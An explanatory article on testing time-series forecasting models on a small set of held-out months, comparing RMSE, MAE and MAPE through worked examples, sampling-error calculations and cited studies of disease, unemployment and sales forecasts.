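# Evaluating forecasting models on held-out months: RMSE, MAPE and small test sets

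## What is measured when months are held out

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's monthly count of chickenpox cases. A forecasting model uses the past values of a series to predict later ones. Because a forecast of next year can't be checked until the year is over, forecasters usually test a model on past data. They hold out the last months of the series, build the model on the earlier months, forecast the held-out months, and measure how far the forecasts are from the actual values. They then summarize the errors as one number per model, such as the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the units of the data, or the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and usually choose the model with the lower number. With only a dozen held-out months, though, a single unusual month can decide which model that is, and the model with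 the lower RMSE does not always have the lower MAPE.

### Where the cut goes

Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used the simplest form of this design in *Epidemiological characteristics and incidence prediction of varicella from 2014 to 2023*. They had the monthly incidence of varicella (chickenpox) in the Chinese municipality of Chongqing from January 2014 to December 2023. They built three models on the 108 months up to December 2022, the training months, and scored the forecasts on the 12 months of 2023, the test months (also called held-out months or the test set). The forecast origin is the last month whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon, h, is the number of months from the origin to the forecast month. From an origin of December 2022, January 2023 is at h = 1 and December 2023 is at h = 12.

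There is no fixed rule for how many months to hold out. The chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook gives about 20% of the series as typical and recommends a test set at least as long as the longest forecast horizon of interest. Test sets for monthly data are often smaller. Tang and colleagues held out 10%, and *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025) holds out the last 24 of the 144 months in the Air Passengers series (1949 to 1960), or about 17%.

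Researchers hold out test months because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still forecast badly. Its residuals (the errors on the training months) are therefore a poor guide to its errors on new months. Researchers often skip this step. In *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, Qi, Nobel and colleagues (2026) appraised 19 studies that forecast the disease across whole populations and found that only three had rigorously tested their models on later, unseen data.

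Picking test months at random, as testers in many other fields pick test cases, can make a forecasting model look more accurate than it is. If June is hidden but May and July stay in the training data, a model can get June nearly right by averaging the two, whereas a forecaster working at the end of December doesn't yet have January's figure. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) demonstrates the problem on operating records from a ship. Under a random split, all six models scored about as well on the test records as on the training records. When the test records were the latest 20%, training and test scores differed sharply for the models that combine many decision trees. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that random splits can still be sound for a model that uses only a fixed number of the series'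 own past values, provided its errors are not correlated from one month to the next.

Putting the test months last does not help if their values still enter training. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, forecast daily temperature with a neural network trained on short runs of consecutive days. When they cut the series into runs before separating training from test data, some training runs contained days from the test portion. In the worst case, with ten blocks taking turns as the test set, this lowered RMSE from 2.89 to 2.30, an apparent improvement of 20.5% that could not be achieved in real forecasting. With a single split into training and test data, the effect was typically under 5%. These percentages come from one daily series and probably do not carry over to monthly data, but monthly data can leak in the same way. Smoothing or rescaling the whole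 series before the split can also leak test values into training.

Pretrained forecasting models have already learned from many other series, some of which may cover the same dates as the test months. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) therefore proposes that every test observation should be later than all the training data of every model being compared.

### One twelve-month path or twelve one-month forecasts

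The same twelve test months can be used in two different tests. In one, the forecaster predicts all twelve from a single origin, h = 1 to h = 12, before seeing any of them. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, used this test to compare Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with classical methods. They simulated 7,200 series, hid the last 12 values of each, and had every method forecast them.

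In the other test, the forecaster predicts one month ahead, waits for the actual value, and then predicts the next month. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of time series prediction models for hemorrhagic fever*, did this for a rodent-borne disease in four Chinese cities. They trained their models on data from 2005 to 2022 and tested them on 2023. The forecast for March 2023, for example, could use the actual count for February. Every forecast in this design has h = 1, and the origin moves forward one month at a time, which forecasters call a rolling origin.

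Forecasting twelve months at once and forecasting one month ahead twelve times both yield twelve errors, so their results tables can look identical. A firm that fixes its budget once, in December, needs forecasts for all twelve months at once, while a clinic that orders supplies every month can use one-month-ahead forecasts, which are usually easier. In the textbook chapter's example of daily Google share prices, the average squared error of the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value, grows as the horizon lengthens from one day to eight.

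Averaging errors over a path also mixes different horizons. One protocol in *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) averages the errors from every step, so a forecast for next month counts as much as one for next year. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a single path from a single series gives only one forecast at each horizon. If the forecast for July, at h = 7, is badly wrong, the test can't show whether the cause was the difficulty of forecasting seven months ahead or something unusual about that July. Some studies address this by repeating the path. *Trends and spatial distribution of pulmonary tuberculosis in China* forecast the twelve months of 2022, added that year's actual values to the training data, and did the same for each year through 2025. Another remedy is to score each horizon separately, as the formulas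 in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) do.

### From errors to a score

Write $y_t$ for the actual value in month $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast of it. The forecast error, as Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define it, is the actual value minus the forecast:

$$e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$$

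A positive error means that the forecast was too low. The word does not imply a blunder, since some part of every month is unpredictable. For $n$ test months, the common summaries are the mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and MAPE:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

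MSE is in squared units, such as squared dollars, so people report its square root, RMSE. RMSE and MAE are both in the units of the data, but RMSE gives extra weight to large misses because it squares them. One miss of 10 adds as much to the MSE as four misses of 5. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every miss is the same size. MAPE divides each miss by that month's actual value before averaging, so it has no units, and a miss of 5 counts for more in a month of 20 than in a month of 100.

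Even RMSE and MAE can rank models differently. In the Chongqing study, a neural network had the lowest RMSE (1.52 cases per 100,000 people) and the lowest MAE (1.19). SARIMA, a classical statistical model with a seasonal component, came second on RMSE, with 1.91 against 1.99 for a hybrid of SARIMA and the neural network, but the hybrid came second on MAE, with 1.47 against 1.49. With only twelve test months, differences this small are hardly enough to rank the two models.

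A score also needs something to stand beside. An RMSE of 40 could be excellent or useless, depending on how hard the series is to forecast, and the usual yardstick is a forecast that takes no skill. The naive forecast, also known as persistence or the random walk forecast, sets every future month equal to the last one observed:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$$

where $T$ is the origin. The seasonal naive forecast takes the same month a year earlier, so that next January equals last January:

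$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-12} \quad \text{for } h \le 12$$

Naive forecasts can be hard to beat. If a series is a true random walk, in which each month equals the last plus pure noise, the naive forecast is the best possible one, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that any model that scores better does so by chance. It also matters which naive forecast is used for comparison. In the textbook chapter's example of quarterly Australian beer production, the naive forecast has an RMSE of 62.7 megalitres, while the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same quarter of the previous year, has an RMSE of 14.3. A model with an RMSE of 40 would beat the first but be far worse than the second. Scaled measures such as the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) build a comparison with a naive forecast into the score.

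### Two models and one low month

A made-up series has twelve test months. The actual value is 100 in eleven of them and 2 in the other, perhaps because a warehouse closed for repairs. Model A misses by 5 in each ordinary month and forecasts 12 for the low one. Model B misses by 10 in each ordinary month and forecasts 3 for the low one.

A's squared errors are 25 in each of eleven months and 100 in the low month, a total of 375. Dividing by 12 gives an MSE of 31.25, and the square root of that is an RMSE of 5.6. B's squared errors are 100 in each of eleven months and 1 in the low month, a total of 1,101, so its MSE is 91.75 and its RMSE is 9.6. For MAPE, A has eleven errors of 5% and one of 500%, because it misses the low month's actual value of 2 by 10. B has eleven errors of 10% and one of 50%.

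| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all twelve months | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| MAE, all twelve months | 5.4 | 9.25 |
| MAPE, all twelve months | 46.25% | 13.3% |
| RMSE, without the low month | 5 | 10 |
| MAPE, without the low month | 5% | 10% |

A has the lower RMSE and B has the lower MAPE, both by a wide margin. Without the low month, A is better on both measures. That month contributes 500 of the 555 percentage points that are averaged to give A's MAPE, even though A's miss there is 10 units, the same as B's miss in every other month. If the misses in the low month stay at 10 for A and 1 for B, B has the lower MAPE only when that month's actual value is below about 16.

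If the last training month was also 100, a naive path forecasts 100 all year, which is exactly right eleven times and wrong by 98 once. Its RMSE of 28.3 and MAPE of 408% are much worse than either model's, but its MAE of 8.2 is better than B's. Unless the low month is the last, a naive forecast made one month ahead carries the 2 forward and misses the following month by 98 as well, which raises its RMSE to 40.

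RMSE and MAPE also disagree on real data. Fan and colleagues compared four models in each of four cities on the twelve months of 2023, and only in Baoji did the same model have both the lowest RMSE and the lowest MAPE. In Xi'an, a neural network that also used environmental data had an RMSE of 17.8 cases, about half of SARIMA's 36.3, but SARIMA had the lower MAPE, 32.3% against 34.2%. Case counts there are many times higher in November and December than from February to May, so an error of a few cases in spring raises MAPE a lot but barely changes RMSE. Fan and colleagues left months with zero cases out of the MAPE to avoid dividing by zero, and they treated RMSE as a primary measure because low counts distort percentages.

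A forecaster comparing models A and B has to decide which error to report, which depends on whether a miss of 10 in the low month counts as a small failure or a huge one. The forecaster also has to decide how far to trust a score from only twelve months. If the series had ended just before the low month, or the closure had fallen a year earlier, the same two models would have had different scores. Tashman observed in 2000 that researchers had paid attention to the choice of error measure but had not formally analysed how to build the test.

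## The case for RMSE, and how it behaves on a short test

RMSE suits a forecaster who thinks that a miss of 10 units matters as much in a slow month as in a busy one. A warehouse that runs ten pallets short has to find ten pallets, whatever percentage of the month's shipments they make up. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, also used inventory as their example, since a firm loses money on the stock it didn't need and the sales it couldn't make, and a percentage error doesn't translate into either. They judged RMSE more useful to decision makers than the five other measures they compared. But those five were percentages, ratios to a naive forecast's error, and a count of wins over the naive forecast, so this is an argument for staying in the units of the data, which MAE also does.

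Squaring the errors makes sense when one large miss does more harm than several small ones that add up to the same total. A clinic that is ten vaccine doses short can borrow them from a neighbour, but one that is 40 short may have to turn patients away. MAE is the same for four misses of 10 as for one miss of 40, while RMSE is much higher for the single miss because it gives extra weight to large errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends RMSE for this reason where large errors are dangerous, and Hewamalage and colleagues mention electricity demand and air pollution as cases in which the peaks may matter most.

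Few real costs grow with the exact square of the error, though. Squaring treats a miss of 40 as sixteen times as bad as a miss of 10, and 40 spare doses as just as bad as 40 missing ones. Woschnagg and Cipan (2004), in a seminar paper titled *Evaluating forecast accuracy* like the textbook chapter, remark that forecasters rarely know their real cost function and use the quadratic one because it makes the mathematics tractable.

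RMSE also has a statistical justification. If a model's errors average zero in the long run, RMSE estimates their standard deviation. If the errors also follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the standard deviation is enough to work out how often errors of any size will occur. With an RMSE of 10 units, about 68% of forecasts fall within 10 units of the actual value and about 95% fall within 20. A shop that wants to run out of stock in only one month in twenty can then hold about 16 units more than the forecast.

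Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, derives a stronger result from the likelihood, $L$, which measures how probable the observed data are if a given model is right. For independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, its logarithm is

$$\log L = -n\log\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2$$

For a given $\sigma$, the forecasts affect the likelihood only through the sum of squared errors at the end, so the model with the smallest sum, and hence the lowest RMSE, makes the data most probable. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, the same steps lead to the sum of absolute errors, and the model with the lowest MAE makes the data most probable. Hodson concludes that neither measure is better in itself and that the choice should depend on the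 distribution of the errors. That advice is hard to apply to a short test, because twelve errors give very little information about the shape of their distribution.

Many forecasters prefer squared error anyway. In *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, Carbone and Armstrong (1982) asked people at a forecasting symposium in Quebec City to write down the criteria they would use to judge methods that project a series from its own past. They kept 145 replies, 70 from academics and 75 from practitioners. Mean squared error (MSE) was the most popular accuracy measure in both groups, named by 30 academics and 20 practitioners. MAPE came second among academics, with 15, and MAE second among practitioners, with 14. Armstrong and Collopy later described this result as a preference for RMSE. MSE and RMSE rank models identically on the same months, since taking a square root never changes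 the order. But MSE is not in the units of the data, so the replies don't show that anyone chose RMSE for its units. Carbone and Armstrong ended by asking whether the stated preferences were reasonable.

### How far a twelve-month RMSE can be from the true one

A model's true RMSE is the value it would settle at over an endless run of months like the test months, and the RMSE from twelve months is an estimate of it. If the errors are independent and normal with mean zero, a standard result gives the size of the sampling error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* uses the same result to put limits on an RMSE.

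Divide each error by the true RMSE, $\sigma$. Each result is then a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum of the squares of $n$ such draws has a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, and that sum is just the test RMSE, squared and rescaled:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{e_t}{\sigma}\right)^2 = \frac{n \cdot \text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_n$$

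With twelve months, 95% of the chi-squared distribution lies between 4.40 and 23.34. Solving for the RMSE gives a range from $\sigma\sqrt{4.40/12}$ to $\sigma\sqrt{23.34/12}$. For a model with a true RMSE of 10, the ranges are:

| Test months | Middle 95% of chi-squared | Middle 95% of test RMSEs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.40 to 23.34 | 6.1 to 13.9 |
| 60 | 40.48 to 83.30 | 8.2 to 11.8 |
| 120 | 91.57 to 152.21 | 8.7 to 11.3 |

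So the same model can score 6.5 in one year and 13 in another without having changed. A score of 10 on twelve months is compatible with a true RMSE anywhere from 7.2 to 16.5. This range shrinks only with the square root of the number of months, and even ten years of test data leave an uncertainty of about 13% on either side. Some of the same chance events affect two models that forecast the same months, so the difference between their scores can be steadier than either score.

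Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, simulated how RMSE varies with sample size. They drew random normal errors with a true RMSE of 1, taking five samples at each size. The five RMSEs ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 with four errors per sample, from 0.81 to 1.10 with ten, and from 1.00 to 1.05 with 100. They concluded that 100 errors are enough to estimate the true RMSE to within 5%. That is too optimistic, because it rests on only five samples. By the chi-squared formula, only about half of all samples of 100 errors give an RMSE within 5% of the truth. For 95% of samples to be that close, each would need about 770 errors, or 64 years of monthly data.

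Even these ranges are close to a best case. When a model forecasts twelve months from one origin, a forecast that is too low in March is often too low in April as well, and errors that move together carry less information than independent ones. Fat tails do more damage. The standard deviation of a test RMSE, as a fraction of the true value, is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa - 1}{n}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their average square. It is 3 for normal errors and 6 for Laplace errors. With twelve months that gives about 20% for normal errors and 32% for Laplace errors, and it takes 30 months of Laplace errors to pin down the RMSE as well as 12 months of normal ones.

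### One month's share of the score

In another made-up test, model C misses by 5 units in eleven months and by 40 in the twelfth, while model D misses by 10 every month. C's squared errors add up to 11 × 25 + 1,600 = 1,875, so its MSE is 156.25 and its RMSE is 12.5. D's RMSE is 10, which is better, although C was closer in eleven of the twelve months. C's one bad month accounts for 85% of its squared error. If C had missed that month by 30 instead of 40, it would have had the lower RMSE.

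Whether D is the better model by RMSE depends on how often C has such a month. C's long-run RMSE equals D's if C misses by 40 once in 21 months on average. D is better if such misses are more frequent, and C is better if they are rarer. One bad month in a twelve-month test isn't enough to tell which is true. Suppose the true rate is one in twelve, so that D is better in the long run. If bad months occur independently, 35% of twelve-month tests will contain none, and in those tests C will have an RMSE of 5 against D's 10.

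Much longer tests have the same problem. In *4Cast Lab*, a paper on an open-source forecasting application, Gogas (2026) compared several methods on the monthly US unemployment rate. The training data ran from 1948 to early 2010, and the test covered 185 months, more than fifteen years. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the rate jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%. The naive forecast for that month was 4.4%, so it missed by 10.4 percentage points.

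The naive forecast's one-month-ahead RMSE over the whole 185-month test was 0.824 points, so its squared errors add up to 185 × 0.824², or about 125.6. The 10.4-point error in April 2020 contributes 10.4², or about 108.2, which is 86% of the total. The other 184 months have an RMSE of about 0.31. At that rate, it would take about 1,140 months of ordinary errors, or 95 years, to match April 2020's contribution.

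This affects the comparison between models as well as the size of the score. A random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, had an RMSE of 0.816, about 1% better than the naive forecast. Forecasting April 2020 0.12 points higher than the naive forecast did, about 4.5% instead of 4.4%, would produce that whole lead. April 2020 can also hide a difference between models. AutoARIMA, which chooses a classical statistical model automatically, had an RMSE of 0.968, 17% worse than the naive forecast. If it also missed April 2020 by 10.4 points, its RMSE in the other months was about 0.60, nearly double the naive forecast's 0.31. Gogas reports the unemployment comparison as a tie, and also uses simulated series to show how easily a search over models finds a false winner.

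### If large misses are what matters

Defenders of RMSE can argue that April 2020 was the month that mattered most. Governments had to pay unemployment benefits to millions of people they hadn't budgeted for, so a measure that gave the month little weight would be useless to them. I agree that the month was important, but I don't think including it in RMSE helps us compare how well models forecast shocks. Gogas points out that a model fitted on earlier data could not have anticipated the break. If every model misses by about ten points, the month dominates every model's RMSE without showing which one is better at forecasting shocks.

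The case for RMSE is stronger where large misses recur and some models handle them better than others, as with winter peaks in electricity demand. RMSE then favors the models that predict those peaks well, but a test needs many peaks to measure that skill, and a twelve-month test includes only one winter.

The usual alternative is MAE, which gives model C 7.9 and model D 10 and so reverses their order. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, contains an identity that explains the gap between the two measures:

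$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|)$$

The last term is the variance of the sizes of the misses. It is zero for D, whose misses are all the same size, and 93.6 for C, more than the 62.7 that comes from C's MAE. Willmott and Matsuura objected to RMSE in 2005 because it mixes the average size of the misses with how much their sizes vary. In their example of four errors, as Chai and Draxler retell it, the MAE stays at 2.0 while the RMSE rises from 2.0 to 4.0 as the misses become more uneven.

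MAE is steadier than RMSE when bad months are rare. If C misses by 40 only once in 50 months, it is the better model in the long run on both measures, with an RMSE of 7.5 and an MAE of 5.7 against D's 10. In a twelve-month test, D still has the lower RMSE about 22% of the time, because one bad month is enough to raise C's RMSE above 10. D has the lower MAE only when C has two bad months in the same year, which happens about 2% of the time. With normal errors, MAE is slightly noisier than RMSE. Its standard deviation over twelve months is about 22% of its true value, against 20% for RMSE. Hodson recounts that Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error was optimal for normal errors, but let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often did better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

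Chai and Draxler think it may be justifiable to drop outliers that are several orders larger than the other errors, especially in small samples, though Hodson criticizes them for this. C's miss of 40 is only eight times its usual miss, so it would not qualify. Dropping it would make C the winner, with an RMSE of 5 against 10. Chai and Draxler's other suggestion suits a short test better. With only four or ten errors, they would rather show the errors themselves than any summary of them. Twelve errors fit in one row of a table, where a reader can see the miss of 40.

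### Why one RMSE can't be compared with another

Because RMSE is in the units of the data, it changes when the units do. Woschnagg and Cipan retell an example by Chen and Yang, who forecast the monthly exchange rate between the Austrian schilling and the US dollar. When they subtracted the mean from the series and multiplied the result by 10, the naive forecast's RMSE went from 0.428 to 4.278, although the forecasts were no worse.

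This also makes RMSE unsuitable for comparing forecasts of different series. The RMSEs of the neural networks for chickenpox in Chongqing and hemorrhagic fever in Xi'an can't show which network forecast better, since one is in cases per 100,000 people and the other in cases. Even in identical units, an RMSE of 10 is very good for a product that sells 1,000 a month and very bad for one that sells 1. When RMSEs are averaged over many series, the largest series dominate the result, and Armstrong and Collopy found that rankings by RMSE changed a great deal from one group of series to another. But Hewamalage and colleagues note that if the series are all sales in dollars, a firm may well want its biggest products to count the most.

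Growth creates the same problem within one series. If a model typically misses by 10%, its RMSE is about 10 when sales are around 100 a month and about 30 when they reach 300, even though its percentage error hasn't changed. Growth also gives later months more weight within a single test year. If sales climb steadily from 100 in January to 200 in December and every forecast is 10% off, October to December account for 39% of the squared error and January to March for 13%.

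RMSE can differ between two periods even if the level of the series hasn't grown, because some periods are harder to forecast. Woschnagg and Cipan cite the economist Ray Fair, who argued that the variance of forecast errors changes over time and that an RMSE therefore doesn't estimate any fixed quantity. For example, based on Gogas's figures, the naive one-month-ahead forecast of the US unemployment rate had an RMSE of at most 0.39 points from May 2010 to December 2019, but at least 0.95 from 2015 to 2024, a period that includes April 2020.

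## The case for MAPE, and why it fails near zero

Percentage errors have no units, so a forecaster can compare MAPEs for series that differ in size or in what they count. In the M-competition of 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared methods on 1,001 series, so they needed a measure like this, and MAPE was one of the main ones they used. RMSE would have been a poor choice because, in a later analysis by Chatfield that Armstrong and Collopy cite, just five of the series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

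Sometimes a small series should count as much as a large one. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, from the software company Blue Yonder, argues for retiring MAPE but makes an exception for GDP forecasts. Suppose one model is 3% off for the United States and 200% off for Tuvalu, while another is 4% off for the United States and 10% off for Tuvalu. The first model has the lower total error in dollars, because 1% of US GDP is about $250 billion and 190% of Tuvalu's is about $125 million. An agency that applies the same policy to every country would still want the second model, which has the lower MAPE, at 7% against 101.5%.

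Percentages also suit decisions about relative change. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that investors measure gains and losses in relative terms, and that customers sometimes care more about relative price changes than absolute ones.

MAPE is also easy to understand. A manager can interpret an average error of 8% without knowing the units or usual level of the series. Blue Yonder cites a 2018 Gartner survey in which MAPE was the most popular measure in sales and operations planning.

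The case for MAPE is strongest in electricity forecasting. Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020) report in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* that it is the most common accuracy measure in the field. They forecast monthly demand up to twelve months ahead in 35 European countries, where average monthly demand ran from 343 units in Montenegro to 43,702 in Germany. An error of 500 units would be about 1% of average monthly demand in Germany but more than all of it in Montenegro. No country's electricity demand comes near zero, and zero means no demand in every country.

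MAPE is safe when the actual values are positive and well above zero, and when zero means that there is none of the thing being measured. *Time-Series Analysis and Age-Stratified Forecasting of Diarrheal Disease in Rwanda* explicitly checks the first condition and finds that, in eleven years of data, no month had fewer than 10,585 cases among children under five, or fewer than 9,510 among everyone else. In the older group's lowest month, a miss of 500 cases is an error of about 5%, and no plausible month would have few enough cases to make the same miss a 500% error.

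Data can also be safe for percentage errors because someone removed the problematic values. The organizers of the M4 competition, a later contest in the same series, excluded negative, zero and near-zero values from its data, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes. Percentage errors behave well on those data, but that is no evidence that they will do so on a forecaster's own series, which nobody has cleaned in this way.

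### One low month

Model A's high MAPE in the warehouse example comes almost entirely from the one low month, when A forecast 12 and B forecast 3 against an actual value of 2.

The trouble comes from the divisor. The table keeps every forecast as it was and changes only the actual value in the low month.

| Actual value in the low month | A's MAPE | B's MAPE | A's RMSE | B's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
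| 4 | 21.25% | 11.25% | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 46.25% | 13.3% | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 96.25% | 25.8% | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | 5.9 | 9.6 |

If the warehouse ships one pallet instead of four before it closes, A's MAPE more than quadruples. The three-pallet difference is only 3% of an ordinary month's shipments, and it changes A's RMSE by less than half a unit. Near zero, halving the actual value roughly doubles A's MAPE, so MAPE depends mostly on how few pallets the warehouse shipped before closing and very little on how well A forecasts.

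The 46% is a reasonable criticism of A if ratios are what matter in the month of the closure, since A forecast six times what the warehouse shipped, but not if a surplus of 10 pallets costs about the same in any month.

### Why more months don't help

A longer test period dilutes the effect of one bad month on RMSE, provided that such months are rare. It may not help MAPE at all, because the expected absolute percentage error can be infinite.

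Treat the actual value $Y$ as random. Suppose that between 0 and some small number $\delta$ its probability density is at least $c$, and that the average size of the miss there is at least $m$, where $c$ and $m$ are both above zero. In words, very low months can happen, and the model doesn't become perfect when they do. The expected percentage error (written here as a fraction) is then at least the part that comes from those low months:

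$$E\left[\frac{|e|}{Y}\right] \ge \int_0^{\delta} \frac{m}{y}\, c \, dy = cm \int_0^{\delta} \frac{dy}{y} = \infty$$

The last step holds because the integral of $1/y$ from $\varepsilon$ to $\delta$ is $\ln(\delta/\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Making $c$ or $m$ smaller only slows the growth.

De Myttenaere and colleagues prove when a fixed forecast has a finite expected percentage error. They cut the values between 0 and 1 into slices, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on. Dividing by a value in the $k$-th slice multiplies the error by roughly $k$, so the expected percentage error is finite only if the sum of $k$ times the probability of the $k$-th slice is finite. (They also require that $Y$ is never exactly zero, and that the same holds for negative values.) If the chance of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ itself, the terms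 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum is infinite. If the chance is $\varepsilon^2$, the sum is finite. So the expected percentage error can stay finite even if a series approaches zero, as long as it does so rarely enough. Zero is the only fixed forecast whose expected percentage error is always finite, since its error is exactly 100% every month.

Suppose each month's actual value is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200, and the forecast is always 100. The RMSE approaches 57.7 as the test gets longer. For MAPE, months with actual values between 0.1 and 1 add about 115 percentage points to the expected score, and months between 0.01 and 0.1 add another 115. Each further tenfold step toward zero adds about the same amount, so the expected MAPE is infinite.

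In half of all twelve-month tests on this series, the worst month has a percentage error above 790%, which adds at least 66 points to the MAPE. Testing on ten years of data does not reduce this effect. In half of all 120-month tests, the worst month has an error above 8,500%, which adds at least 71 points. A longer test gives the series more chances to come very close to zero, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more months.

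MAPE can still fail when data come in whole cases or whole cents, even though nonzero values then can't get arbitrarily close to zero. If the count is sometimes exactly zero, the expected percentage error of any positive forecast is infinite. If the forecaster drops the zeros, the expectation becomes finite, but months with one or two cases can still account for most of the score.

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated nine kinds of series. They set eight well above zero, mostly at levels around 100, so that percentage errors could be calculated. The ninth imitated intermittent demand, with a sale in only 30% of periods and zeros in the rest. The chance of a sale in all twelve test periods was about one in 1.9 million, so MAPE was useless for these series, and the study relied mainly on a scaled error.

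### What software does with a zero

The documentation for *mean_absolute_percentage_error*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, includes an example where the actual values are 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and the forecasts are 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The function returns 112,589,990,684,262.48. Since it reports fractions instead of percentages, that is a MAPE of about 11 quadrillion percent. Without the zero, the MAPE is 11.4%.

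The number comes from a small constant, about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, that the function uses in place of the zero in the denominator. TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* describes the same approach for a library of measures used with neural networks. Keras, another neural-network library, uses $10^{-7}$ by default, according to Posit's *metric_mean_absolute_percentage_error*. With that constant, the same four forecasts would score about 25 million percent. The two results differ by a factor of 450 million only because the constants differ.

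Dropping the months with zeros is more dangerous than reporting scores like these, which at least look wrong, because the result looks normal. In the warehouse example, A's MAPE rises from 21% to 46% to 96% as the low month's actual value falls from 4 to 2 to 1. If the value falls to 0 and the software drops the month, A's MAPE is 5%. It would also be 5% if A had forecast 5,000 pallets for that month. Kolassa, a forecaster who has written about MAPE's shortcomings on a statistics question site, objects to dropping zeros for this reason, since it implies that nobody cares what the forecast was when the actual value was zero.

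Researchers still exclude some values when they calculate MAPE, and they usually say so, as Fan and colleagues did. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a neural network for forecasting, leaves out exact zeros but keeps near-zero values. Under that rule, a value of 0.01 can dominate the score even though a value of 0 has no effect on it.

Dropping zeros also changes which forecast scores best. Blue Yonder simulated a product that sells on average once in a hundred days. With the zero-sales days dropped, forecasting the true average of 0.01 a day gave a MAPE of 99%, while forecasting one sale every day gave 0.25%, because the shop had sold exactly one on nearly all the remaining days. A shop that restocked using the second forecast would receive a hundred items for each one it sold.

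A third option is to replace each zero with 1. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026) specifies this rule, although its test periods contained no zeros. The rule seems harmless enough for a count of patients, but it gives up MAPE's main advantage, that the units don't matter. If the closed warehouse ships 0 pallets and the analyst enters 1, A's forecast of 12 is 1,100% too high and its MAPE is 96%. If the same warehouse counts boxes, with 50 to a pallet, A's forecast is 600 boxes, the analyst still enters 1, and A's MAPE is almost 5,000%.

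A better rule, from *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, is to report which cases had an undefined denominator instead of quietly substituting an arbitrary constant. With twelve test months, one sentence is enough, for example "MAPE covers ten months; the other two had no sales, and the forecasts for them were 3 and 12."

### Too high, too low, and the wrong zero

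Even far from zero, MAPE treats forecasts that are too high and too low differently. For positive data, a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100%, because the lowest sensible forecast is zero, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Forecasting 1 when the actual value is 7 gives an error of 86%, and forecasting 7 when it is 1 gives an error of 600%.

The asymmetry of MAPE has confused experts. Hyndman, who co-wrote the textbook chapter on forecast accuracy, admits in Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors* that his 2006 paper with Koehler had the asymmetry backwards. The same post gives the opposing view, from Goodwin and Lawton, that MAPE is symmetric. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. Both descriptions are correct, because misses of equal size around the same actual value give the same percentage error, but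 swapping the forecast and the actual value changes it, and so does missing by the same factor in the other direction. As a result, a forecaster who is unsure of the outcome can lower the expected MAPE by forecasting low.

Always forecasting zero gives a MAPE of exactly 100% on any positive series. In the warehouse example, this useless forecast has an RMSE of 95.7, yet its MAPE is far better than the 408% of the naive path, which was exactly right in eleven months out of twelve.

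Seasonal data cause a milder form of the near-zero problem. Suppose a disease has four months with 10 cases each, six with 40 and two with 100, and a model misses by 5 cases every month. Its MAPE is 23.75%. The four quiet months have 8% of the year's cases but account for 70% of that score. A health service that cares about the winter peak but uses MAPE would be choosing its model mainly by its accuracy in the quiet months.

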